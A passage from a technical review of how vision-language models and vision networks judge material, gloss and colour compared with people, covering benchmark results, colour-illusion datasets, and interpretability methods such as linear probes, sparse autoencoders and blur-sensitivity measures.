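People's and Qwen's overall scores on the first task are about three points apart, but people did better when the shape changed than when the light did, and Qwen did the opposite. If the five tasks are equal in size, each half of the first task has 300 trials, so Qwen's 2.6-point lead under changed light is about eight trials, and a different selection of trials might reverse it. People's nine-point lead under changed shape is about 27 trials, which is better evidence of a real difference. The same pattern appears in the second and third tasks, but those reuse the same objects, so they don't confirm it independently.

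Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the artificial shapes may partly explain Qwen's weakness, since people may generalise better to unfamiliar objects. Another possibility is that Qwen compares patches at matching positions in different images. When only the light changes, the object's outline, scratches and stains stay in place, whereas a new shape changes the outline and moves the marks and highlights. Testing the same materials with the surface pattern shifted between images would show whether Qwen depends on that alignment.

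The researchers also conclude that VLMs, like people, can use context to recognise materials in difficult cases. The overall scores don't support this, because adding context lowered accuracy for people and for nine of the 12 models. They base this conclusion on the hardest fifth of the trials, where accuracy rose, but they picked that fifth separately for each model, using its own results without context.

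Picking trials this way produces a rise even if context is useless. Suppose a model guesses, and repeats the same guess in all seven runs of a trial. Its hardest fifth will be trials it got wrong every time, so it will score 0% on them. Any change to the pictures that makes the model guess afresh will bring the score to about 50%. The rise should also be largest for the weakest models, because more of their failures are due to bad luck, and the researchers found this pattern. They could remove most of this problem by choosing the hard trials from one set of runs without context and measuring the effect of context against a second such set, as long as the model also guessed afresh in the second set.

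In the fourth task, people found exactly the right set of matches in 21% of trials and Qwen in 11%. Most of the VLMs selected too many objects in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people. A tendency to accept poor matches would explain this, and it also appears in the fifth task.

### Different gloss, different metal, same material

The fifth task lets us compare a model's answer about the material with its answers about appearance. For this comparison, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues used only pairs with different roughness or metallic settings, so "the same material" was always wrong. When people reported that the two objects differed in both gloss and metallic appearance, they still called the materials the same in 14% of cases. Qwen did so in 39.5% of such cases.

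These answers are compatible. A person can correctly say that the kettle looks glossier by the window than it did under the clouds but is still the same steel. Constancy requires noticing the difference in appearance and attributing it to the light. Qwen's mistake was giving this answer for materials that differed.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. First, each percentage covers only the pairs that the respondent reported as different in both ways, so the 39.5% and the 14% are based on different sets of pairs. Second, Qwen answered the question about the material before it compared the gloss, and asking in the reverse order might make its answers agree better. Still, Qwen called materials the same more often than people did whatever differences it reported, so a general bias towards answering "the same" probably accounts for much of the gap.

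Such a bias could raise a model's score. On the question about the material, Qwen scored 68.3% and people 63.3%, while Gemma-4-31B did best, with 71.2%. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored only 24.5% on this two-way question, and its agreement with people was no better than chance. Either it often failed to give a usable answer, or it gave the same, usually wrong, answer almost every time. In the second case, always giving the opposite answer would score about 75%, more than any model or the people scored. If most pairs had the same material, Qwen could beat people by answering "the same" more readily. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pairs with the same material and pairs with different materials, would show whether Qwen's lead comes from this bias.

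People and Qwen also compared pairs with identical roughness and metallic settings. When only the shape differed, people reported a difference in gloss in 36.6% of cases and Qwen in 22%. People reported a difference in metallic appearance in 25.7% of cases and Qwen in 9.7%. When only the light differed, people reported a gloss difference in 62.8% of cases, and Qwen's rate was similar.

Whether Qwen did better or worse than people here depends on the standard. The settings were identical, so "no difference" is correct as a statement about the surface. But the question was which object *appears* glossier, and on that question Qwen was less sensitive than people to the effect of shape. It may have discounted the shape successfully, or it may have missed the change in the highlights. Its poor matching across shapes makes the second explanation more likely. We could check by giving it pairs that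 differ in both shape and roughness, since a model that discounts shape should still report the difference in roughness. (A probe of its activations could show whether it registers a difference that it doesn't report.)

Qwen and people agreed closely on which lighting makes objects look glossy. Both rated objects as glossier in the light of a machine shop or a Chinese garden and less glossy in the light of a small cathedral. Qwen therefore shares some human errors, and research on gloss suggests that this is easier to achieve than it sounds.

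### Networks that make people's mistakes about gloss

Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021) wrote in *Gloss perception* that no program working from images reproduced human gloss judgments across all shapes and viewing conditions. The same year, Storrs and colleagues reported a network that came close to this for one kind of scene without being taught anything about gloss.

The researchers rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, about half of them glossy and half matte. Without any labels, a network called a PixelVAE learned to summarise each image in ten numbers and to predict its pixels with the help of that summary. The researchers then found the boundary between those sets of ten numbers that best separates glossy from matte images, and took an image's distance from it as the network's estimate of gloss. For comparison, they trained another network on the same images, with correct labels,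 to classify them as high or low gloss.

Both kinds of network separated glossy from matte surfaces with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then had 20 people rate the gloss of 50 new images. The network trained without labels predicted these ratings better (R² = 0.84) than the surfaces' true specular reflectance did (R² = 0.73), while the network trained with labels predicted them less well than either (R² = 0.40).

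The difference was larger for known human errors. In 20 sequences of images, the material stayed the same while the bumps grew deeper, and people usually judged the deeper bumps to be glossier. The network trained without labels predicted these errors with a median R² of 0.71. The one trained with labels scored −1.45, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Storrs and colleagues chose sequences on which the two networks disagreed, and for half of them they also picked cases where they could see the illusion themselves. This is an efficient way to test which network is more like people, but it exaggerates how much the two would differ on ordinary images.

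The network can share people's errors without working as people do. People stop seeing highlights as reflections when the highlights don't fit the surface's shape. But when the researchers slid the highlights sideways so that they no longer fitted the bumps, the network's estimates of gloss didn't fall measurably. The two networks also had different architectures, so the lack of labels may not be what made one of them more humanlike. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the mixture of two training goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. Agreement with people's gloss judgments was highest for a mixture of the two.

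Morimoto and colleagues tested a much wider range of scenes, using 3,888 images that showed 36 objects in 36 kinds of lighting from three viewpoints each. The 295 participants whose data they analysed moved a slider to adjust the specular reflectance of a reference object until it looked as glossy as the object in the test image. The average settings correlated only 0.52 with the true values, and no participant exceeded 0.75. But one person's settings typically correlated 0.86 with the average of the others', so most of the errors were shared.

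The researchers then looked for the simplest network that could predict the human settings. The smallest had a single filter, a 15 × 15 pixel grid with a weight at each pixel for each of three colour channels. The network slides this filter across the image, and its estimate of gloss depends only on the filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. After training on human settings, the filter responded to a bright blob in darker surroundings, with some preference for diagonal streaks. The network's estimates correlated with the human settings at 0.65 on average for images it was not trained on.

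A far larger network, trained on the true reflectance with many extra images, gave estimates that had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance but less than 0.5 with people's judgements. The images therefore contained enough evidence for a system that knew this rendered world well. Without that evidence, people's errors would have been unavoidable, and it would be unfair to judge a model against the true reflectance. People hadn't been trained on this rendered world, so their errors may still have been reasonable.

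Annotators can nearly all agree on which surfaces are glossy and still be physically wrong. If an audit used their labels, a VLM that recovered the true reflectance would lose marks wherever those labels were wrong, while one that did little more than find bright blobs could score well. Human labels are the right standard for predicting how glossy a car's paint will look to buyers, a use that Morimoto and colleagues suggest. They are a poor substitute for measurement when a robot has to know whether a floor is slippery.

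The filter also shows how much a result can depend on the test images. A deeper network with three layers predicted the human settings better than the single filter on the rendered images. On 185 real photographs that eight people had unanimously classified as matte or glossy, the single filter was right 91.9% of the time and the deeper network 71.9%. (The researchers set each network's cut-off between matte and glossy to suit these same photographs, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.)

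### Three standards for colour

People readily describe a pixel's colour but not its gloss, so a test of colour can compare a model's answers with pixel values, the physical surface or human judgment.

Take a red shirt whose fabric reflects 60% of red light, 20% of green and 20% of blue. It hangs in bluish-green light with strengths of 0.3 in red, 1.0 in green and 0.9 in blue. Multiplying the two for each colour, as in the formula L = E × R, gives the light that reaches the camera:

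red: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18  
green: 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20  
blue: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The pixels are a slightly greenish grey. If the rest of the room is visible, people can tell that the light is bluish-green and will probably see a red shirt. If the photograph shows nothing but a square of the fabric, they will probably see grey. A model that answers "red" is right or wrong depending on the question:

| Question | Standard | Is "red" right? |
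|---|---|---|
| What colour are the pixels in this part of the picture? | Pixel values | No |
| What colour is the fabric? | Surface colour | Yes |
| What colour does the shirt look to most people? | Human judgment | Yes with the room in view, probably not without it |

"What colour is the shirt?" could be asking about the fabric or about the pixels in the image. In everyday speech it usually means the fabric, so "red" is a reasonable answer for a red shirt that appears another colour under coloured light. A tester who takes the correct answer from the pixels will mark it as an error. The model may still have used the image, since discounting the coloured light requires evidence from the rest of the room, or it may have guessed from what such shirts usually look like.

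### Realistic colour illusions

The questions in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) specify whether to judge colour by pixel values or by how it looks to people. The paper's dataset, RCID, has 19,000 images, half of them controls without an illusion. One picture shows an athlete whose uniform looks red although the picture has no red pixels. The accepted answers range from grey to green if the question specifies "pixel values", but the answer is red if it asks about human eyes.

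The researchers made 2,000 images of this kind by laying a coloured filter over photographs. The other 17,000 show two regions to compare, such as the walls on either side of a baseball player. A darker or lighter background changes how bright each region looks in some images, and dark stripes do in others. An image generator turned simple patterns of squares or stripes into these realistic scenes, which keeps models from recognising a famous picture. Tests on classic illusions, such as those in VI-Probe, also face this problem. The generated surfaces never existed, so they have no reflectance, and answers can be checked only against pixel values and human judgments.

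Five people judged each image, and the researchers kept an illusion if it deceived at least three of them. Only 21.6% of the illusions deceived all five, so the "human" answer usually isn't unanimous.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on the illusions before and after the researchers trained it on both kinds of question. Each cell gives the share of answers that matched the pixels, then the share that matched people's answers. The remaining answers matched neither.

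| Illusion | Question specifies | Before: pixels / people | After: pixels / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Pixel values | 20.0% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 24.3% |
| Filter | Human perception | 19.8% / 64.6% | 12.1% / 82.3% |
| Background | Pixel values | 35.4% / 41.2% | 83.9% / 6.9% |
| Background | Human perception | 32.4% / 37.4% | 8.1% / 79.0% |
| Stripes | Pixel values | 30.3% / 35.2% | 84.5% / 9.8% |
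| Stripes | Human perception | 28.3% / 40.1% | 15.4% / 76.7% |

Before this training, the wording of the question made almost no difference to the model's answers. On the filtered photographs, those answers score 20% under one standard and about 65% under the other, so the score means little unless we know which of the two questions the tester meant to ask. On the other illusions, the model's answers were spread fairly evenly over the three options, so they are weak evidence that it saw what people see.

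After training, the model gave different answers to the two questions. It may have learned to use different evidence for each, but shortcuts could also produce some of the gains. The filter's colour always contrasted with the object's original colour, so a model could work out the colour that people see and name a contrasting one whenever the question mentions pixels. Testing the model with filters similar in colour to the object would reveal this shortcut.

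A "human-like" answer can also come from prior knowledge. A model that calls a fire engine red through a green filter may have corrected for the filter, or it may be relying on the usual colour of fire engines. Mao and colleagues found that complex scenes misled both people and LLaVA more often than pictures of single objects, and they see this as a sign of prior knowledge. But they acknowledge that a complex scene also has more surfaces from which to work out the filter's colour. A tester could separate the two explanations by repainting the fire engine blue before applying the filter, because a model that corrects for the filter would then answer "blue".

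GPT-4o and Gemini, the commercial models in the study, scored only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing when they compared two regions in control images, which contain no illusion. Most of their errors on the illusions therefore can't be attributed to the illusions. For this reason, the researchers first fine-tuned open models on controls, and those models then scored above 75% on images without illusions.

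Language isn't necessary for the effect. Pure vision models trained to compare two rectangles on backgrounds of different brightness scored above 95% on new controls but did worse on illusions. They had trained only on controls. If contrast with the background usually gave the right answer in the controls, relying on it was sensible to learn, and the illusions were built to make it fail.

### Colour constancy in VLMs and in a specialised network

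Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 VLMs on constancy of colour, size and shape, mostly with photographs and videos. (They give the number of test items as 236 in some places and 253 in others.) Mean accuracy was 58.8% for colour, 58.4% for size and 72.3% for shape. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about ten points higher on colour on average, but this trend explained only about 10% of the variation between models.

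The researchers illustrate colour constancy with a white wall that people still see as white under different lights. They hope such items reveal whether a model understands an object's own colour or repeats colour patterns from its training data. A white wall can't distinguish the two, because a model relying on its prior would also answer "white". The test needs a matched control, such as a grey wall lit so brightly that its pixels equal those of the white one, with enough of the room in view to show how each wall is lit. A model that calls both walls white is relying on its prior or on the pixels, and a second pair under dimmer light would help show which.

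Without a no-image baseline, we can't tell how much of the 58.8% came from such priors. Sun and colleagues raise a similar doubt, asking whether the models' constancy is genuine or a by-product of the training data. The models tested are also old by now, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the best of them.

Removing particular cues gives stronger evidence about how a system reaches its answer. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues did this with their surface-colour network, which had learned from rendered images and their true surface colours. They trained its final part further on normal versions of the virtual scenes from the toy-lizard task, then tested it on versions that lacked one of three cues to the colour of the light.

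The first cue is the colour of the object's immediate surroundings, which normally changes with the light. The second is the brightest patch in the scene, which an observer can assume to be white. The third is the average colour of the scene, which an observer can assume to be grey. The researchers disrupted the third cue either by adding coloured objects or by recolouring the surfaces already there. The table shows the average change in their constancy index, on which 100% is a perfect match to the surface colour.

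| Cue removed | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate surroundings | −19 points | −17 points |
| Brightest patch | −5 points | −6 points |
| Average colour, by adding objects | −18 points | −51 points |
| Average colour, by recolouring surfaces | −74 points | −83 points |

The network scored 0.76 on an overall measure of agreement with people, where 1 would mean it agreed with people as much as they agree with each other. The best simpler method for correcting coloured light scored 0.57, and a method that uses only the brightest patch scored 0.02.

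Unlike the gloss network trained on true reflectance, this one resembled people without learning from their answers. This may be partly because removing the cue left too little information in the image for a better answer. If the light turns yellow and someone recolours the surfaces towards blue to compensate, the picture looks much as it would under neutral light. Any observer who relies on the picture will then misjudge the lizard, so the large drops in the last row are little evidence about whether people and the network use the same method.

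Adding coloured objects is a more informative test, because the original surfaces still show the effect of the light. People lost 18 points in this test and the network lost 51, which suggests that the network depends more on the average colour of the scene. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues caution that the index is unreliable in this condition. The network assigned nearly the same colour to several of the lizards, so a tiny change in its output could change which lizard it chose.

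## What do a model's internal activations record about the scene?

The VLMs that failed on ShadowBench may still record the direction of the light in their activations without using it in their answers. Researchers can look for such information by training a small classifier to predict a scene property from the activations, splitting the activations into simpler parts, or matching them to words.

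### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a vision encoder records if the light comes from the left or the right. We collect photographs with known light directions, run each one through the encoder and save the activations at one layer, averaged over all the patches. Each photograph then becomes a list of numbers h, perhaps 768 of them. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

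score = w · h + b

A positive score means "left" and a negative score means "right". Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels, but leaves the encoder unchanged.

A good fit to the training photographs doesn't show that the activations record the light. With 768 numbers per photograph, some set of weights will almost always sort 400 photographs perfectly, even if we assign the labels by tossing a coin. So the probe has to predict the light in photographs it wasn't trained on. Those photographs should also show different scenes from the training set, because otherwise the probe could learn that a particular room has its window on the left.

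Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. They choose the layer using a third set of photographs, the validation set, and use the test set only for the final score. If they chose the layer with the best test score, that score could be high partly by chance.

A high test score doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the light direction. If the left half of a picture is brighter, a probe could detect that from the pixels. One control is to train the same probe directly on the model's input. Another is to train it on shuffled labels, which should reduce the test score to chance. A third is to train it on a few simple measurements of the picture, such as the position of each shadow, instead of the activations.

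### Seven questions about pairs of regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) turned physical properties into yes/no questions about two regions, A and B, of the same photograph. Three of the questions are whether A and B are made of the same material, whether B is the shadow of A, and whether B supports A. The other questions concern depth, flat surfaces and occlusion, where something in front divides an object into separate visible parts.

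For each question, the researchers took labelled photographs from existing collections, 400 for training and 100 for validation. They averaged the activations over each region to get two vectors, v_A and v_B. For questions where swapping the regions leaves the answer unchanged, such as the one about material, the probe received the absolute difference |v_A − v_B|. For support and depth, where the order matters, it received v_A − v_B.

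The five networks tested were OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv1 and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and VQGAN and Stable Diffusion, which generate images. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" pair higher than a random "no" pair. Guessing gives 50%.

| Question | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion |
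|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same material | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 65.5% | 83.6% |
| Object and its shadow | 94.9% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| Support | 90.6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Parts of one occluded object | 81.2% | 79.9% | 84.4% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| Greater depth | 99.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 99.6% |
| Same plane | 92.3% | 91.4% | 94.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Perpendicular planes | 71.8% | 71.3% | 82.1% | 62.0% | 86.0% |

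DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion did best on every question, though OpenCLIP was less than a point behind on shadows. The networks differ in size as well as training, so the scores don't show which kind of training works best. All five networks are now old.

The only baseline is random guessing, so the highest scores are hard to interpret. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, so a probe that detects nearness could match many shadows to their objects without information about the light. In photographs of rooms, things near the bottom of the picture are usually closer to the camera, so position is also a clue to depth. A probe given only the regions' coordinates would show how much these clues contribute to the scores.

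Position helps a probe less with material, but the kind of object can reveal the answer. In one example from the paper, the matching regions are two paintings behind glass. A probe could match them because both are paintings, without any information about how glass reflects light. Zhan and colleagues suggest that scores on material are lower because the networks may model it poorly or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

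### Testing a probe outside its training range

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) probed for another fact about a scene, the direction from which the camera views it. The rendered scenes show a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. To remove position as a clue, Ding adjusted the camera's aim and zoom as it moved around the spheres, keeping their centres at the same two pixels. Only the perspective, shading and shadows changed.

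Ding trained linear probes on eight models, including image generators and vision encoders. In new scenes with familiar camera paths, the probes' average error in estimating direction was between 2.1 and 6.9 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. Probes on the models' input did much worse, so the models' layers had made the direction easier to read. But a small network given only measurements of the outlines of the spheres and shadows had an error of 3.6 degrees. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the models recorded anything beyond these measurements.

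The difference appeared when Ding moved the camera to positions unlike any in the probes' training data. The measurement network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes' error stayed between about 6 and 8 degrees on seven of the eight models. This is good evidence that the activations contain something more general than the outlines. It doesn't show that the models can handle unfamiliar viewpoints, since their own training data may have included similar ones.

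The result also depends on the objects. Ding repeated the test with cylinders on two of the models, PixArt-α and DINOv2, and both probes failed at the new camera positions. With scanned household objects, the probes on some image generators were off by more than 90 degrees.

### Probes for light and surfaces

In *Where Should the Lamp Go?*, Chen (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a VLM, to predict how far to the left or right the light on a face was. On rendered faces, the probes on layers 31 and 32 gave the best results. On real faces, the error was between 40 and 67 degrees, depending on the layer, which is worse than the 35 degrees that guessing would give.

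Qwen may still record the light direction in real photographs, and the probe may miss it because it learned to rely on something peculiar to the renders. Another of Chen's experiments makes this explanation more likely. DINOv3 transferred best to real faces among five encoders, so Chen built a larger, nonlinear reader on its activations to find a lamp's direction from two photographs, one with the lamp off and one with it on. After training on renders alone, the reader had an error of 34.5 degrees on real faces. Adding real faces to the training data cut the error to 8.2 degrees on five new people. DINOv3 itself hadn't changed, so its activations already contained the information, but a reader trained only on renders hadn't learned to extract it. Training Qwen's probe on real faces would be a fairer test of what Qwen records.

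DINOv2's last-layer activations change little when the lighting of a scene changes, but they may still record where the light comes from. In *PI-Light* (2026), which presents a method for relighting photographs, the activations before and after a lighting change had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. When the lighting stayed the same but the image quality got worse, the similarity fell to 0.90. The paper concludes that this layer is largely insensitive to light. That is good enough for checking that relighting hasn't altered the scene itself. But if light from the left always shifts the activations slightly in one direction, a probe can detect the shift by giving that direction a large weight.

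A more powerful probe can extract more information from a model's activations, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. In *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* (2025), researchers attached small convolutional probes to the inner layers of a network trained only to predict albedo, the colour of a surface apart from the light on it. They trained the probes on 10,000 examples to predict which way each surface faced. The predictions looked plausible, but convolutional probes can learn to estimate shape from shading by themselves, so the result needs to be compared with that of the same probes attached to an untrained network.

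### Splitting activations into features

A probe can only look for properties that a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned set, called a dictionary:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in this patch. For a patch of sunlit brick, an SAE might use one feature for the brick texture, one for red and one for the edge of a shadow. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the number of active features:

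minimise ‖a − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖², with at most k of the z values different from zero

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) use a version of the sparse autoencoder that computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Because it can use so few features at a time, it has to learn patterns that recur across many images. They trained one dictionary of features on three vision models and found features common to all three, including ones for colours and textures.

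Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, allowing eight to be active per token. To find the features relevant to depth, they used a linear probe that estimates depth from DINOv2's activations. They ranked the features by their average strength and by how much each feature's direction affected the probe's output.

They then altered the images and recorded how the top 100 features responded. One alteration blurred small areas to suppress shadows, another smoothed the image but kept object outlines, and a third filtered it to emphasise perspective lines. The features formed three main groups according to which alterations affected them. The researchers looked at images that activated each group and identified one group as responding to perspective lines, one to shadows and soft changes in brightness, and one to abrupt changes in the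 fineness of texture.

Altering the images gives better evidence than only looking at examples, but blurring a shadow also blurs any fine texture in it, so the alterations don't isolate the cues completely. Fel and colleagues also found that some features responded to a mixture of cues. Rendering the same room with and without shadows would test the shadow features more cleanly. The ranking shows only which features matter to a depth probe, which researchers attached because DINOv2 doesn't output depth itself.

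Hundreds of other features were active only on the registers, four extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Judging from example images, Fel and colleagues associate these features with properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting style, motion blur or lens distortion. A probe that averages only the patch tokens would not use the registers directly.

An SAE can also miss information. For two activation vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98, like those in *PI-Light*, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 4% of their squared length. Fel and colleagues' SAE explained just over 88% of the variance in the activations, leaving just under 12% unexplained. The 4% and 12% are fractions of different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but an SAE could leave out changes of that size and still reconstruct the activations well. Failing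 to find a feature for the light direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't record it.

Fel and colleagues themselves doubt that activations are simply sums of a few independent features. They found features for position, such as "left" or "bottom", that were active across the whole dataset, and many feature directions were more alike than that theory predicts. They propose that a token combines several blends of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. On that view, "brown" would be a region around a typical example, so no single direction would fully capture it.

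### Putting visual tokens into words

SAE features come without names. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for descriptions of visual tokens by comparing them with the activations that a VLM's language model produces for text. They ran nearly three million image captions through the language model and stored its activations for words in context. For each visual token, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. For a patch showing a tall building, one match was the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

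GPT-5 judged the matches using the five words and the image, with the patch and its neighbours outlined. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one word described something in the outlined area, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 VLMs, 68% of tokens were interpretable. Two older methods, which compare tokens with the language model's vocabulary instead of words in context, gave 32% and 24%.

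Scores varied widely around the average. Molmo-7B-D scored 86%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33–35%. Krojer and colleagues built nine of the 15 VLMs themselves by connecting existing encoders to existing language models, so the average isn't a good guide to the models people use.

They also compared GPT-5 with human judges on 1,020 cases and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, which measures agreement beyond chance. If both judged half of the tokens interpretable, 0.68 would mean that they agreed on 84% of cases. But both could be applying a generous rule. In a photograph of a street, at least one of "car", "road", "building", "sign" and "tree" is likely to fit something. Giving the judge words from a different street photograph would show how many tokens pass by chance.

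The choice of captions also matters for scene properties. Captions usually name objects and seldom mention where the light comes from. A token that recorded the light direction might therefore match the word "wall", and a reader couldn't tell from that word that the token also recorded the light. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their captions may influence the results, and say they didn't study whether the information they found affects the VLMs' answers.

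### When a feature's label is wrong

Researchers often name an SAE feature after the images or patches that activate it most, which can be misleading. Fel and colleagues found features that are active all around an object, such as a rabbit, but not on the object itself. When they removed the rabbit, the feature around it switched off, so that feature depends on an object elsewhere in the picture. A map of the active patches alone suggests that it represents the background.

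Properties that usually occur together cause a similar problem. If all the images that activate a feature show birds with dense brown spots, the feature could represent the spots, their density or their colour. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how well different kinds of explanation settle such questions. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two similar test images, then asked which image would activate the feature more. With a written description, it was right between 59% and 74% of the time, depending on the images and the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The similarity of the images made the test hard, but the written descriptions still left out much of what distinguished the features.

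One method strengthens or weakens a feature and turns the changed activations back into a picture. If strengthening the feature adds spots without changing their colour, the feature probably represents spots. Adding these pictures to examples of high and low activation improved accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on three collections of bird and car images. On the more varied ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose by 0.4 points for one encoder and fell by 0.7 points for the other.

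Examples of low activation helped more, raising accuracy by between 1.7 and 6.9 points when added to the high-activation examples. The reconstructed pictures can also be misleading, because the network that generates them has learned what usually appears together. It might make the spots brown because spots in its training images were usually brown, even if the feature has nothing to do with colour.

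Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked features against human labels instead. They used photographs of birds labelled for colour, shape and pattern, and everyday scenes labelled for objects. For each label, they found up to three features whose activity coincided with it best. They then used an image editor to change one thing, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted, and checked whether the features responded:

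score = average change in the features for what was added − average change in the features for what was removed

If the "spotted" features always switch on and the "plain" features always switch off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. Features that don't respond score 0. For the everyday scenes, the researchers only removed objects, so the highest possible score was 1.

Features that closely matched the labels didn't always respond correctly to the edits. With one common kind of SAE trained on birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. A larger dictionary has more features that can match a label for the wrong reason. For example, if most of the spotted birds were photographed on branches, a feature for branches would match the label "spotted" fairly well, but painting spots on a bird wouldn't activate it.

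All the SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs hadn't separated into features. One existing measure of interpretability barely distinguished an untrained SAE from the trained ones, and the untrained SAE scored higher than them on another. A good score on those measures is therefore little evidence that features mean anything.

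These SAEs had at most 4,096 features and used one vector for a whole image, so the results may not apply to Fel and colleagues' much larger dictionary for individual patches. The labels also didn't cover lighting. Küchler and colleagues photographed scenes with a lamp on and off, and those pairs would allow a similar test of features for light.

### Readable information that doesn't control the output

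Ding also tested whether PixArt-α, an image generator, uses the viewpoint information that a probe can read from its activations. In the scenes with spheres, the viewing direction corresponded to the same two directions in the activations, whatever the spheres' size and spacing. When Ding replaced the values along these two directions with their averages at one layer, the error of a probe on the next layer rose from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing a similar amount of other variation raised it only to 9 degrees, so the later layers received much of their viewpoint information through these two directions.

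Ding then set the values to match a different viewpoint while the model regenerated the picture. The new values corresponded to a turn of 90 or 180 degrees, but the view turned by at most 7 degrees. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed instead. This test covered only eight of the 16 pictures, those that the generator could reproduce accurately without any edit.

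Ding suggests that the viewpoint depends on evidence spread across the floor, shadows and background, while the edit changed only the patches on the spheres. If so, PixArt-α may still use viewpoint information stored in other patches.

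## Does the evidence get lost in the vision encoder or go unused by the language model?

When a VLM misidentifies a steel kettle as plastic, its vision encoder may have failed to record what distinguishes the two materials, or its language model may have received that information without using it. A better encoder would fix only the first problem. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so researchers compare it with a probe's prediction from the encoder's output.

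### Comparing a probe with the model's answer

Suppose we train a probe to tell steel from plastic, then give the probe and the full VLM the same new photographs. Each photograph produces one of four results:

| | VLM right | VLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | The information was available, and the VLM may have used it | The information was available, but the VLM didn't use it successfully |
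| Probe wrong | The VLM used something the probe couldn't read, or relied on a prior | The encoder may not have recorded the information |

We need to compare the probe and the VLM photograph by photograph, because we can't tell from their overall scores which photographs each got right. If the probe is right on 80 of 100 photographs and the VLM on 60, the probe could be right on anywhere from half of the VLM's 40 errors to all of them. The probe could also be right by luck. If it guessed between two options, it would be right on about half of the VLM's errors, which would look like unused evidence.

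The probe also has an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact task. And a VLM can fail just because it is biased towards one answer. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 70% when the light comes from the left and 60% when it comes from the right. It always answers "left" and scores 50%, but counting its answer as "left" only when that probability is above 65% would make every answer correct. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) argues that a gap between probe and answer isn't evidence of a deeper failure if this kind of correction closes it.

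A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels to measure how well it would do by chance. The paper warns that the information may still be present even where the real probe did no better than chance. Those probes read an average over the image's features, which could hide a thin shadow.

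### Blurring the region that a question concerns

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much a VLM's output changes when the relevant part of the picture becomes blurred. Let p(t) be the probability of each possible next token t with the original picture, and p′(t) its probability after the blur. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

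VSI = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / p′(t))

If "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.037, using natural logarithms. Zhang counts any value below 0.05 as insensitive. The table applies this cut-off to other invented cases.

| "Yes" before the blur | "Yes" after the blur | VSI | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | Insensitive |
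| 90% | 60% | 0.226 | Sensitive |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.036 | Insensitive |
| 55% | 45% | 0.020 | Insensitive |

In the third case, the odds of "yes" fall from 999:1 to 24:1, so the blur removed a lot of evidence. In the last case, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". A low index therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored the region.

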